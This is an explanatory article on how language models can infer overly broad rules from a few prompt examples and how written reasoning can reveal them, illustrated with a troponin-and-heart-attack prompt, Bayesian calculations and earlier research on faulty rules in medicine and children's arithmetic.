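# Using a language model's written reasoning to detect overgeneralised rules learned from a few examples

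## Elevated test results, few-shot prompts and written reasoning

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. If the prompt opens with a few solved cases, known as few-shot examples, the model will usually handle the next case in the same way without being retrained. For example, the prompt might give six patients' test results and diagnoses before describing a new patient. The model has to infer which details matter, and six cases are rarely enough to determine this. Several rules can fit all six, and some of those rules are too broad.

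A shortcut rule, such as "an elevated biomarker means disease", is a simple rule that gives right answers on the cases seen but fails on others because it leaves out conditions that matter. Many current models write out steps on the way to an answer, and this text, known as written reasoning or chain of thought, sometimes states such a rule. A rule counts as stated if the text asserts it outright or includes a step that only follows if the rule holds. A reader who knows the subject can then find the fault from the text alone, even when the answer is right. However, the text may not describe what produced the answer.

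Written reasoning began as a prompting technique, in which the user got the model to break a problem into intermediate steps before answering. Developers have since trained models to write out long reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 series is the well-known early example. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes a model's conclusion from the logic leading to it, and objects that most evaluations score only the conclusion, typically on medical licensing questions. It also distinguishes inductive reasoning, which goes from observations to a general principle, from deductive reasoning, which goes from premises to a conclusion. A few-shot prompt requires both, because the model has to infer a rule from six patients and then apply it to the seventh. The model may never write out the first step, but the second often needs the rule as a premise, so a reader has a chance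 of seeing the rule there.

### What "elevated" means

A biomarker is something measurable in the body, often a substance in the blood, that gives information about health or disease. Laboratories print a reference interval beside each result, and "elevated" means only that the result is above the top of that interval, called the upper reference limit. For many tests the interval covers the middle 95% of a healthy reference group, so 2.5% of healthy people have results above it and 2.5% have results below it.

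Doctors often order many tests at once, which raises the chance that a healthy person gets a flagged result. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, the chance that every result falls inside its 95% reference interval is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of healthy people would get at least one flag. About 40% (1 − 0.975^20) would get at least one high result. Tests on one blood sample are rarely independent, so the true figures will differ and will usually be lower, but healthy people still commonly get at least one result outside its interval.

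A stricter limit helps with this. It does much less about people who are ill with something else that raises the same marker. Take 1,000 patients, with figures invented for illustration, of whom 100 have the disease in question:

| Illustrative population | Marker elevated | Marker not elevated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the disease | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
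| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The test detects 95 of the 100 sick patients, but only 34.5% of the patients with an elevated marker (95 of 275) have the disease. Anyone who reads "elevated" as "diseased" is wrong about the other 180. They make up a fifth of the patients without the disease, far more than the 2.5% expected among healthy volunteers, because people who come to a hospital tend to have other health problems.

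The test result still changes the probability of disease, but it is a mistake to treat it as a definite diagnosis. Before the test, each patient had a 10% chance of disease. An elevated marker raises that chance to 34.5%, and a marker that is not elevated lowers it to 0.7%.

How far the probability shifts depends on where it started. Write *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, *s* for the share of sick patients with an elevated marker (the sensitivity, here 0.95) and *f* for the share of the others with an elevated marker (here 0.20). The chance of disease given an elevated marker is then

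*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This gives the 34.5% above when *p* is 10%, and 83% when *p* is 50%, with the same test and the same limit. Clinicians call *p* the pre-test probability, and they learn in training to estimate it before they interpret a result. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a diagnosis alone is not enough when a model suggests pneumonia, because a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance can mean very different things to the clinician who has to act.

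### Troponin and heart attack

Troponin is a good test case because the marker is excellent and the shortcut is still wrong. Heart muscle uses this protein to contract, and, as the World Heart Federation explains, injured muscle releases it into the blood. A high level therefore points to injury. A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is something narrower, the death of heart muscle cells because too little blood reached them. Doctors call that shortage ischaemia. (The European Society of Cardiology (2026) now describes heart attacks as one type of myocardial infarction. Everyday English uses the two terms interchangeably, and the example below does too.)

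Four cardiology societies jointly maintain the standard definition. The current version dates from August 2026 and replaces the one from 2018, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026). In it, Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, ask for two things together:

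- Acute injury to the heart muscle. Troponin must rise or fall between measurements, and at least one value must lie above the 99th percentile for the patient's sex.
- Evidence that ischaemia is involved. Symptoms can supply it, as can new changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity), imaging of an acute problem in a coronary artery, or imaging of newly lost or newly malfunctioning muscle in a pattern that fits ischaemia.

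The limit here, the 99th percentile, is stricter than the usual one. It flags 1% of the healthy reference group, so even 20 independent tests with such limits would flag only about 18% of healthy people. Mills and colleagues still write that "no single criterion can confirm the diagnosis". They list many other causes of acute injury, including inflammation of the heart muscle, sepsis, a clot in the lungs, epileptic seizures, some cancer drugs and strenuous exercise.

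Chronic kidney disease matters most for the example, because it can keep troponin high for months without a heart attack. At low concentrations the kidneys clear troponin from the blood, and Mills and colleagues report that halving the kidneys' filtration rate doubles the baseline level. Part of the elevation also comes from real heart damage, since kidney disease often goes together with slow changes in the heart. The earlier version of the definition, *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2018)* by Thygesen, Alpert and colleagues, noted that with high-sensitivity tests most patients with end-stage kidney disease exceed the limit. Milder disease has the same effect less often. *Association of troponin-defined myocardial injury with adverse long-term survival*, a national study of adults with chronic kidney disease who were not in hospital, found that 26.6% had a troponin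 value above the limit. Those patients also died sooner on average, so the elevation was a sign of a real health problem, though not of a heart attack in progress.

A second blood sample is the main way to tell the two situations apart, because the troponin level changes over hours during a heart attack but stays roughly the same in chronic injury. Mills and colleagues give a change of less than 20% as a sign that the injury is chronic and stable, but warn that this figure reflects only the imprecision of the tests. Thygesen and colleagues found changes between samples as useful in kidney patients as in anyone else. However, they noted that a kidney patient who arrives long after the chest pain began may show no visible change, and that a heart attack should still be diagnosed if the clinical evidence is strong. The rule "a changing troponin plus ischaemia" is therefore also a simplification,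 though a much better one than "elevated troponin".

### Six patients in a prompt

Suppose someone wants a language model to sort emergency patients and puts six solved cases in the prompt. All the values are illustrative, including the single upper limit of 20 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for everyone, whereas a real laboratory would use separate limits for women and men.

| Patient (illustrative) | Complaint | Troponin on arrival, ng/L | Three hours later, ng/L | New ischaemic ECG changes | Kidney function | Answer in the prompt |
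|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| A | Chest pain | 60 | 240 | Yes | Normal | Heart attack |
| B | Chest pain | 45 | 180 | Yes | Normal | Heart attack |
| C | Breathlessness | 90 | 310 | Yes | Normal | Heart attack |
| D | Chest pain | 5 | 5 | No | Normal | No heart attack |
| E | Breathlessness | 8 | 9 | No | Normal | No heart attack |
| F | Dizziness | 6 | 6 | No | Normal | No heart attack |

All six answers in the table are correct, but in every case where troponin is high, it is also rising, the ECG has changed, and the kidneys are fine. A model would therefore get all six right whether it had inferred the cardiologists' rule or just "elevated troponin means heart attack". It is more likely to learn the second rule, partly because that rule is simpler.

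The two rules give different answers for a seventh patient, who has chronic kidney disease and has come for a check before a knee operation, with no chest pain and an unchanged ECG. Troponin is 80 ng/L on arrival and 82 three hours later. The shortcut gives "heart attack". Under the Universal Definition the answer is "no heart attack", because the level is high but steady and there is no sign of ischaemia. This suggests a chronic elevation that should be investigated. If the model's written reasoning includes "troponin is four times the upper limit, and elevated troponin indicates a heart attack", the faulty rule is visible. The same sentence could appear in the reasoning about patient A, alongside a correct answer.

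A model could learn a narrow or a broad overgeneralised rule from these examples. The narrow rule is that elevated troponin means heart attack. The broad rule is that any elevated marker means the patient has the disease the question asks about. The broad rule must specify that disease because the seventh patient does have a disease, just not the one in question, so a looser version of the rule would be true by coincidence. The six patients cannot show which rule a model holds, because troponin is the only marker in the table, and neither can the seventh. Testing for the broad rule requires other markers. For instance, one could present a patient with raised C-reactive protein, which increases in many infections and inflammations, and ask about one particular disease. A model that treats troponin too simply may still handle C-reactive protein correctly, so a reader who finds the narrow rule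 in the model's written reasoning should not report the broad one on that basis.

### The asthma rule

Long before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers in a well-known medical case caught a program's false lesson by reading its rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as riskier 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. But another program in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

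Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so any doctor would object to this rule, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The program learned from data on asthma and survival but could not take the treatment into account. Its rule therefore left out the condition that the patient gets intensive care. That condition held for the patients in the data but would stop holding as soon as a hospital used the predictions to send people with asthma home.

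Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have caught this, because they would have received the same care and the asthma rule would have kept improving the predictions. That makes the problem harder to detect than the shortcut in the troponin prompt, which one well-chosen seventh patient exposes. Catching the asthma problem took someone who read the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it there, and the project chose logistic regression for use on patients. Removing asthma from the network's inputs would have given little reassurance, because the larger worry was about similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

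The 2015 paper returned to the pneumonia data with a model that people can read and that predicts about as well as the opaque ones. It is a generalised additive model with a limited number of interactions between pairs of features. Leaving those pairs aside, it has the form

log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

where each *f* is a curve or a score that a doctor can look at on its own. The asthma score came out negative, and the old false lesson was visible again. So were some relatives of it, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with a history of heart disease, plausibly for the same reason. A doctor who disagrees with a score can redraw it or set it to zero.

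That last option marks the difference between a readable model and a language model that writes about its own reasoning. In the additive model, the asthma score a doctor reads is the number that goes into the sum, so setting it to zero changes the log-odds for every patient with asthma by exactly that amount. A language model produces a sentence such as "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" from billions of internal numbers that nobody reads. The answer that follows may depend on that sentence, or on some feature of the prompt that the written reasoning never mentions. An explanation that the user asks for after the answer cannot have helped to produce that answer.

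## How a handful of examples can teach too broad a rule

The asthma rule came from hospital records that included no patients with asthma and pneumonia who got only ordinary care. A few-shot prompt with six patients has a more extreme version of this problem, because it leaves out almost every kind of patient. When several rules give the right answer on every example, the one a language model applies depends mostly on its biases from training. If those biases lead to a broader rule than the prompt's author intended, the model overgeneralises even though its rule fits every example.

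People also have to choose among rules that fit the same few examples, but *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) points out that they tend to settle on explanations systematically. This probably makes it hard for someone writing a prompt to notice that the examples fit more than one rule. A cardiologist who picks six patients as examples will see one sensible reading of them.

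Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which features a model favours by giving it prompts of 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well (*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*). In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers followed each feature.

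The models were two versions of GPT-3, which is long obsolete, but the results show that the same kind of prompt taught them different rules. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over the other features that fit the labels, but they differed on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the label could also stand for whether the two sentences shared their words, the original GPT-3 followed word overlap in 69.5% of the test cases. The version with further training to follow instructions did so in 39.2%.

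Some evidence suggests that when models infer a wrong rule, it tends to be too broad. *InductionBench* (2025), which tests whether models can infer formal rules from examples, found that incorrect rules were often completely wrong or too general, and that few were too specific. However, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), the model tended to string together features of earlier positive examples on the harder problems. Its final rule on these problems never matched the true one, whereas a Bayesian rule learner found the true rule 22.7% of the time. For the troponin patients, a rule strung together this way might be "chest pain or breathlessness, troponin of at least 45, normal kidneys", which is too narrow and would give the right answer for the kidney patient by luck.

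### The calculation with two rules

Bayes' theorem shows how much a set of examples should move a learner from one rule to another. The calculation is the same as for a diagnostic test, with the rule in place of the disease and the labelled patients in place of the test result. A patient who fits both rules gives no reason to prefer either, like a test that comes back positive equally often in the sick and the healthy.

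Suppose a learner considers only two rules. The shortcut is "elevated troponin means heart attack", and the guideline rule is "a changing troponin plus signs of ischaemia means heart attack". Before seeing any cases, the learner gives the shortcut a probability of 0.7 and the guideline rule 0.3. Suppose also that 5% of the labels in the prompt are wrong, so that a label agrees with the true rule 95% of the time. (All these figures are illustrative.) Then

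odds after the examples = odds before × P(labels if the shortcut is true) / P(labels if the guideline rule is true),

where the odds are those of the shortcut against the guideline rule. They start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.

All six patients in the prompt fit both rules, so their labels have the same probability under each, 0.95^6 or about 0.74, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at 2.33, and adding sixty more patients who fit both rules would not change them.

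Adding one patient with an elevated but steady troponin, no sign of ischaemia and the label "no heart attack" lowers the shortcut's probability from 70% to about 11%. The label has a 5% chance of appearing if the shortcut is true, because it would have to be an error, and a 95% chance if the guideline rule is true. This multiplies the shortcut's odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A second such patient would divide the odds by 19 again.

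| Examples in the prompt (illustrative) | Odds of the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut | Predicted chance that the next such patient gets the label "heart attack" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.33 | 70% | 68% |
| Six patients who fit both rules | 2.33 | 70% | 68% |
| The six, plus one elevated patient without a heart attack | 0.12 | 11% | 15% |
| The six, plus two | 0.006 | 0.6% | 6% |

The last column averages the two rules' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. It cannot go below 5% because of the wrong labels.

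How much a counterexample lowers a learner's confidence in the shortcut depends on how sure the learner was to begin with and how reliable the labels are. A learner that starts out 99% sure of the shortcut would still be 84% sure after one counterexample and 22% sure after two. If one label in five were wrong, a learner that started out 70% sure would drop only to 37% after the first counterexample, because it could more easily attribute the counterexample to a labelling mistake.

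The least realistic assumption is that the learner chooses between only two rules. If the added patient has chronic kidney disease, the new label also fits the rule "elevated troponin means heart attack unless the patient has kidney disease". This rule is also a shortcut, and it is dangerous because it would miss every heart attack in a kidney patient. A second patient of the same type would fit it too. Evidence against it could come from a kidney patient who did have a heart attack, or from someone with healthy kidneys whose troponin was high for another reason, such as an inflamed heart muscle. The choice of counterexamples therefore matters as well as their number, because each one separates only some of the rival rules.

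Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. If the examples distinguish the intended task from every competing task, the probability left on the competing tasks shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The rate depends on which competing task is hardest to distinguish from the intended one. Their experiments use arithmetic on remainders after division by 17. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, so repeating it doesn't show which of them is intended.

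They also trained small networks to infer the operation from examples and varied how much evidence the average example carried. The networks' average error was 0.06 with eight examples at the highest setting, and 0.13 with 32 examples that each carried a quarter as much evidence. An ideal learner would have had almost no error in either case.

### Does a network compute this?

The calculation models the inference but does not show that a language model performs it. Several theorists do describe learning from a prompt in these terms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for example, treats it as inference over concepts that the model acquired in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on general text. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training shapes the network so that its output approximates what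 Bayes' rule would give, at least on the kind of data it trained on. The network does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicit list of rules when it reads a prompt.

The best support comes from small networks on artificial tasks, where researchers can work out the ideal answer exactly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that such networks came close to that answer, and generally came closer with more pretraining and longer prompts. These conditions are very different from those of a commercial model reading about chest pain, so the finding may not apply there.

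Some results fit the calculation badly. Si and colleagues also tried replacing half of their 16 examples with texts that only the intended feature could explain. At 5% label noise, eight such examples should divide the odds of the rival rule by 19^8, or about 17 billion, which is enough to outweigh any ordinary leaning towards it. But when the intended feature was the less usual one, such as text length, the average rate at which the instruction-trained GPT-3 followed it rose only from 30.5% to 51.6%. That is a large increase, but far smaller than an ideal learner would show.

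*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones lowered accuracy only slightly. The models apparently used the examples mainly to recognise the type of text, the possible answers and the format. They already had a way of doing the task. If a model uses the six troponin patients in the same way, it learned from them only that it should sort emergency patients into two groups, and it already had the rule about troponin.

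A more direct objection comes from Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, who gave small models examples with nonsense words as labels, varying the word from one example to the next. A Bayesian learner should find such labels uninformative and fall back on what it knows. Instead, the models put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". Liu concludes that the models pick from the answers they have seen in the prompt, whether or not those make sense. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that a prompt full of nonsense answers is good evidence that the next answer will be nonsense too. But a theory that can absorb almost any result in this way is not much use for predicting what a model will do with a new prompt. The two-rule calculation is better as a guide to choosing examples than as a forecast of the model's behaviour. (A model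 might also go by how closely the new patient resembles the earlier ones, with no general rule involved.)

### Which cases go into the prompt

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model has before it sees any examples, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the examples in the prompt. They trace acquired shortcuts to skewed examples, and suspect that instinctive shortcuts make acquired ones easier to pick up. Both kinds could affect a model's answer to the troponin prompt, because the prompt's six patients are skewed and medical texts often link a high troponin with heart attacks.

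Most of the shortcuts in the survey rely on irrelevant features, such as a particular word, the position of a sentence or the writing style. Elevated troponin, however, is real evidence of a heart attack, so a prompt author who checks the examples for irrelevant patterns would find nothing wrong with it. Results from this literature may therefore understate how easily this kind of shortcut gets into a prompt.

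The crudest error in selecting examples is to give them all the same answer. When all eight examples had the same label and the right answer was the other one, the six models that Liu tested were right at most 12% of the time, against 51–86% with balanced labels. One exception raised the score of the largest model, Qwen3-8B, from 0% when all eight labels were "cat" to 42% when one of them was "dog". These were base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, and the effect was weaker in one chat model with its normal prompt format. Even so, a prompt whose six examples were all heart attacks would fit the rule "always answer heart attack", which is broader than any rule about troponin.

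Balanced and correct examples can mislead too. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that are now old could tell if one sentence follows from another. Some of the problems were traps for a model that relies on matching words. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" contains "the student waited" but does not imply it. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 40.2% of such traps right with no examples, but only 9.3% with three ordinary examples chosen at random. It got 22.0% right when the examples included written reasoning and the model had to reason as well. On two other kinds of trap, accuracy with reasoning recovered most of what it had lost.

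The three examples may have taught GPT-3.5 the matching rule, or they may simply have made it answer "follows" more often. Its accuracy on similar-looking problems where the second sentence did follow also rose, from 67.5% to 96.7%, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. GPT-4 does not fit the pattern, because its accuracy on the same traps improved from 80% to 92% with examples.

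The most relevant experiment on newer models is in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote the examples in a prompt and changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct. In a sentiment task with 32 examples, they changed the opening of a sentence praising a film from "I can say" to "I can't say", and its label from positive to negative. When all the examples in the prompt were rewritten, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, did only mild damage, so the models had not just lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of reversals can make reversal part of the rule the model applies.

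The largest Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected. The same was broadly true on hard logic problems, where the rewriting added distracting facts to the eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. This seems to contradict the survey by Song and colleagues, who report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts. The age of the models may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also test different things. A large model has already learned what positive sentiment is, and odd examples do little to change that. The same resistance would be a disadvantage if the model had already learned the shortcut and the examples were meant to correct it.

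### Habits from pretraining

A clinical study shows that language models can use a shortcut of this sort before they see any examples. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models read the social history in hospital notes and classify the patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. For notes with no evidence of drug use, they measured how often the model reported some anyway (the false-positive rate). They then compared this rate between patients who drank or smoked and patients whose notes recorded neither.

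| Prompt for Llama-3.1-70B | False positives, drinkers | False positives, no recorded drinking | False positives, smokers | False positives, no recorded smoking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.1% |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| Warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
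| Instruction to reason in steps | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

With no examples, the model wrongly reported drug use for two thirds of the drinkers, so the examples cannot have taught it to associate the two. Sakib and colleagues think the association probably comes from pretraining. The three examples were chosen to cover different combinations of substance use, and they did reduce the errors. For alcohol, however, the error rate fell by about as many percentage points among the other patients as among the drinkers. The gap between the two groups stayed at 37 points, and with up to eight examples it was still 35. The examples made the model less likely to report drug use in general but did little to weaken the link with alcohol. They worked better for smoking, where the gap shrank from 31 points to 18 and then to 10.

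Written reasoning gave the lowest error rates for drinkers and smokers and narrowed the alcohol gap to 27 points, but a third of the drinkers still got a false label. Llama3-Med42-70B had a false-positive rate of 66.9% for drinkers even with three examples, despite being adapted for medicine.

To test whether the mentions of alcohol caused the errors, the researchers deleted them from the notes. With no examples, Llama-3.1-70B's error rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions therefore cause some of the errors, but the remaining rate is still almost twice that for patients with no recorded drinking, so something else in the drinkers' notes must account for the rest of the difference. A reader who saw "the patient drinks, so drug use is likely" in the model's reasoning would have found a cause of the errors, though perhaps not the main one.

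Running the prompt without its examples can test whether the model already had the broad rule. If the model still applies the rule to the same patients, the rule did not come from the examples, though choosing better ones may still help.

### Rationales that already contain the rule

Prompt authors often add a short explanation, or rationale, to each solved case to show the model how to reason. For patient A, the rationale might be "troponin is elevated, so this is a heart attack". The label is correct and the rationale sounds plausible, but it states the shortcut outright. If the model writes the same sentence about the seventh patient, it may be repeating the prompt rather than applying a rule it inferred from the cases.

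Si and colleagues added a rationale to each of their ambiguous examples, using one fixed sentence that named the feature they wanted the model to use. In the instruction-trained GPT-3, this raised the share of answers that followed the less usual feature from 30.5% to 64.3%. Replacing half the examples with unambiguous ones raised it to 51.6%, though in the original GPT-3 replacement worked slightly better than rationales. If current models behave similarly, six rationales that all read "elevated, so heart attack" could outweigh a counterexample in the troponin prompt.

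A study of fertility treatment, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), looked at the quality of the rationales. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for 200 patients under three kinds of prompt. The first had no examples. The second had five randomly chosen cases with brief rationales, all of them ordinary in vitro fertilisation or a close variant. The third had six cases that doctors had picked to cover the main types of treatment, with thorough rationales. Two specialists scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

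| Mean score | No examples | Five random cases, brief rationales | Six chosen cases, thorough rationales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical clarity | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.56 |
| Use of key information | 4.30 | 4.42 | 4.66 |
| Clinical accuracy | 3.85 | 3.91 | 4.18 |

The brief rationales did not significantly improve clinical accuracy over having no examples, even for the ordinary patients they resembled. Liu and colleagues attributed this to "pattern imitation", in which shallow examples elicit shallow reasoning. One error they list resembles the troponin shortcut. In a case involving genetic testing of embryos, the reasoning produced with the weaker prompts based the starting dose of a fertility drug on one hormone level alone and left out the patient's weight and the need for extra embryos. This also happened without examples, so the brief rationales did not cause the error, though they failed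 to correct it.

The chosen cases differed from the random ones in number, variety and depth all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped. The model also received the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan and had to write reasoning that led to them, so the scores measure how well it justified a known answer. Its reasoning could arrive at the doctor's correct dose for one patient but give the wrong dose when applied to the next.

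Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured how rationales affect the answers themselves. They ran four models on six benchmarks with six examples each, and chose examples that the model had got wrong when given no examples. The benefit varied widely. On a sarcasm-recognition test, average accuracy was 58.7% with examples alone, 81.4% with rationales written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and 55.6% when each model wrote its own rationales. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, o3-mini's rationales lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 60.8%.

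They also shuffled the rationales, so that each example came with an explanation that belonged to another. This usually lowered accuracy compared with using rationales selected by a measure of faithfulness. For rationales written by GPT-4o-mini, the average drop was 10 percentage points. The content of a rationale therefore matters, not just its presence. However, a shuffled rationale is plainly wrong for its example, whereas "elevated, so heart attack" is a passable account of patient A. A rationale like that could teach too broad a rule without lowering accuracy on patients like the six.

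Strong models do not always follow the rationales in their examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that in mathematics, recent strong models tended to ignore the content of worked examples and use them mostly for the format of the answer. Dhaini and colleagues similarly found that on school mathematics problems, simply telling the models to reason step by step gave 80.9%, better than any set of examples with randomly selected rationales. Mathematics may be a special case, since a model that can already solve the problem gains little from someone else's method. When the task is to sort patients by an author's own criteria, the model depends more on the examples, so it seems more likely to echo their rationales.

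An author can check whether the model is echoing the rationales by deleting them from the prompt while keeping the six patients and their labels. If "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" then disappears from the model's reasoning, the model was probably echoing the rationales. If it stays, the rule came from the choice of patients or from pretraining. Running the seventh patient with no examples helps to tell those two apart.

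## How a wrong rule differs from a wrong answer

Better examples help only if someone notices that the model has the wrong rule. Marking its answers is a poor way to find out, because a bad rule can produce a right answer and a good rule a wrong one. The table shows all four combinations of rule and answer, using patient A from the prompt and the kidney patient, whose troponin was steady at about 80 ng/L.

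| Illustrative reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule | Patient A: "Troponin rose from 60 to 240 and the ECG shows new ischaemic changes, so this is a heart attack." | Patient A: "Troponin was 60 and is still 60, so the injury is chronic and this is not a heart attack." |
| Unsound rule | Patient A: "Troponin is three times the upper limit, and elevated troponin indicates a heart attack." | Kidney patient: "Troponin is four times the upper limit, and elevated troponin indicates a heart attack." |

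In the top right cell, the model copied the first troponin value twice. It needs to read the table more carefully, but its rule doesn't need to change. In the bottom row, the model reasons the same way about both patients, and a grader who checks only the answers would mark its answer for patient A correct.

Mistakes can also cancel out. If a model with the shortcut misread the kidney patient's 80 as 8, it would answer "no heart attack", which is correct. A single right answer, even on a well-chosen patient, is therefore weak evidence that the model's rule is sound.

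### Bugs in subtraction

This distinction goes back to research on children's arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) described a computer system designed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake. They tested it on 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. They used the programmers' word "bug" for a fault in the pupil's procedure.

One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug works out 15,300 − 9,522 as 14,222 instead of 5,778. The same pupil gets 185 − 72 right, because no column needs borrowing, and would get a perfect score on a test of such problems.

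Teachers often blame errors like these on carelessness. In an earlier report from the project, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues concluded that pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but that the procedures are often wrong. Whenever a column came to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit to be carried and dropped the units digit, so he got 3,191 for 2,975 + 1,828. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his answers were random. That sum came from a word problem, which he had set up correctly on scratch paper. The teacher saw only the wrong answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

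In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) set a demanding standard for this kind of diagnosis. Saying that a pupil has a certain bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn contrasted bugs with slips, which are unintended actions that produce no such pattern. By the same standard, saying that a model uses the troponin shortcut means predicting that it will answer "heart attack" for the kidney patient and for someone whose troponin is high because of sepsis. It should also answer "no heart attack" for a patient whose heart attack is so recent that troponin has not yet risen.

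Teachers can easily settle on the wrong bug, or faulty rule, to explain a pupil's mistakes. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers had to identify a simulated pupil's bug. One team saw the answer 17 + 5 = 13, tried a few similar sums, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit of the same column. This rule fitted every answer they had seen. The program then gave them 21 + 39, for which their rule predicts 51, but the simulated pupil's answer was 15. The answers were consistent with adding up all the digits. The sum 21 + 39 is a discriminating case, one for which two candidate rules give different answers. The team had not found such a case because their test problems were too similar to the first example.

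Some bugs may have the same origin as the troponin shortcut. In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) argued that pupils infer procedures from examples, contrary to the common view that they learn by being told. Brown and VanLehn quote a suggestion that pupils who always borrow, even when they don't need to, may have seen a series of examples that all required borrowing.

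Not every wrong answer comes from a consistent rule. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose about half of the children. Those children may have had no such rule, or the programs may have missed it. There is no reason to expect a language model's errors to be more consistent.

### Slips, gaps in knowledge and invented facts

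Besides rule errors and slips, a model can lack a fact that it needs, or make one up.

| Fault | Example (illustrative) | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule error | "Elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" | The same error appears on other patients whose troponin is high for another reason |
| Slip | The model copies patient A's first troponin value twice | The error usually disappears when the model answers again |
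| Missing knowledge | The model looks for another cause of a steady, high troponin but does not know that kidney disease is one | The error disappears when the prompt supplies the fact |
| Invented fact | "The ECG shows new ischaemic changes", about the kidney patient | The patient's record contradicts the statement or does not contain it |

Rule errors are hardest to distinguish from missing knowledge, since a model may leave out a condition because it doesn't know about it. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, by Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025), three small models sorted intensive-care stays by the type of breathing support. A common source of error was the assumption that any record of a ventilator or its settings meant invasive ventilation, which uses a tube in the windpipe. Such records can also come from treatment with a mask or with high-flow oxygen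 through the nose. This is an overgeneralised rule like the troponin shortcut, but Pungitore and colleagues describe it as a knowledge gap. The prompt briefly defined each treatment, which counts somewhat against their reading, though the definitions may not have told the models which records each treatment produces.

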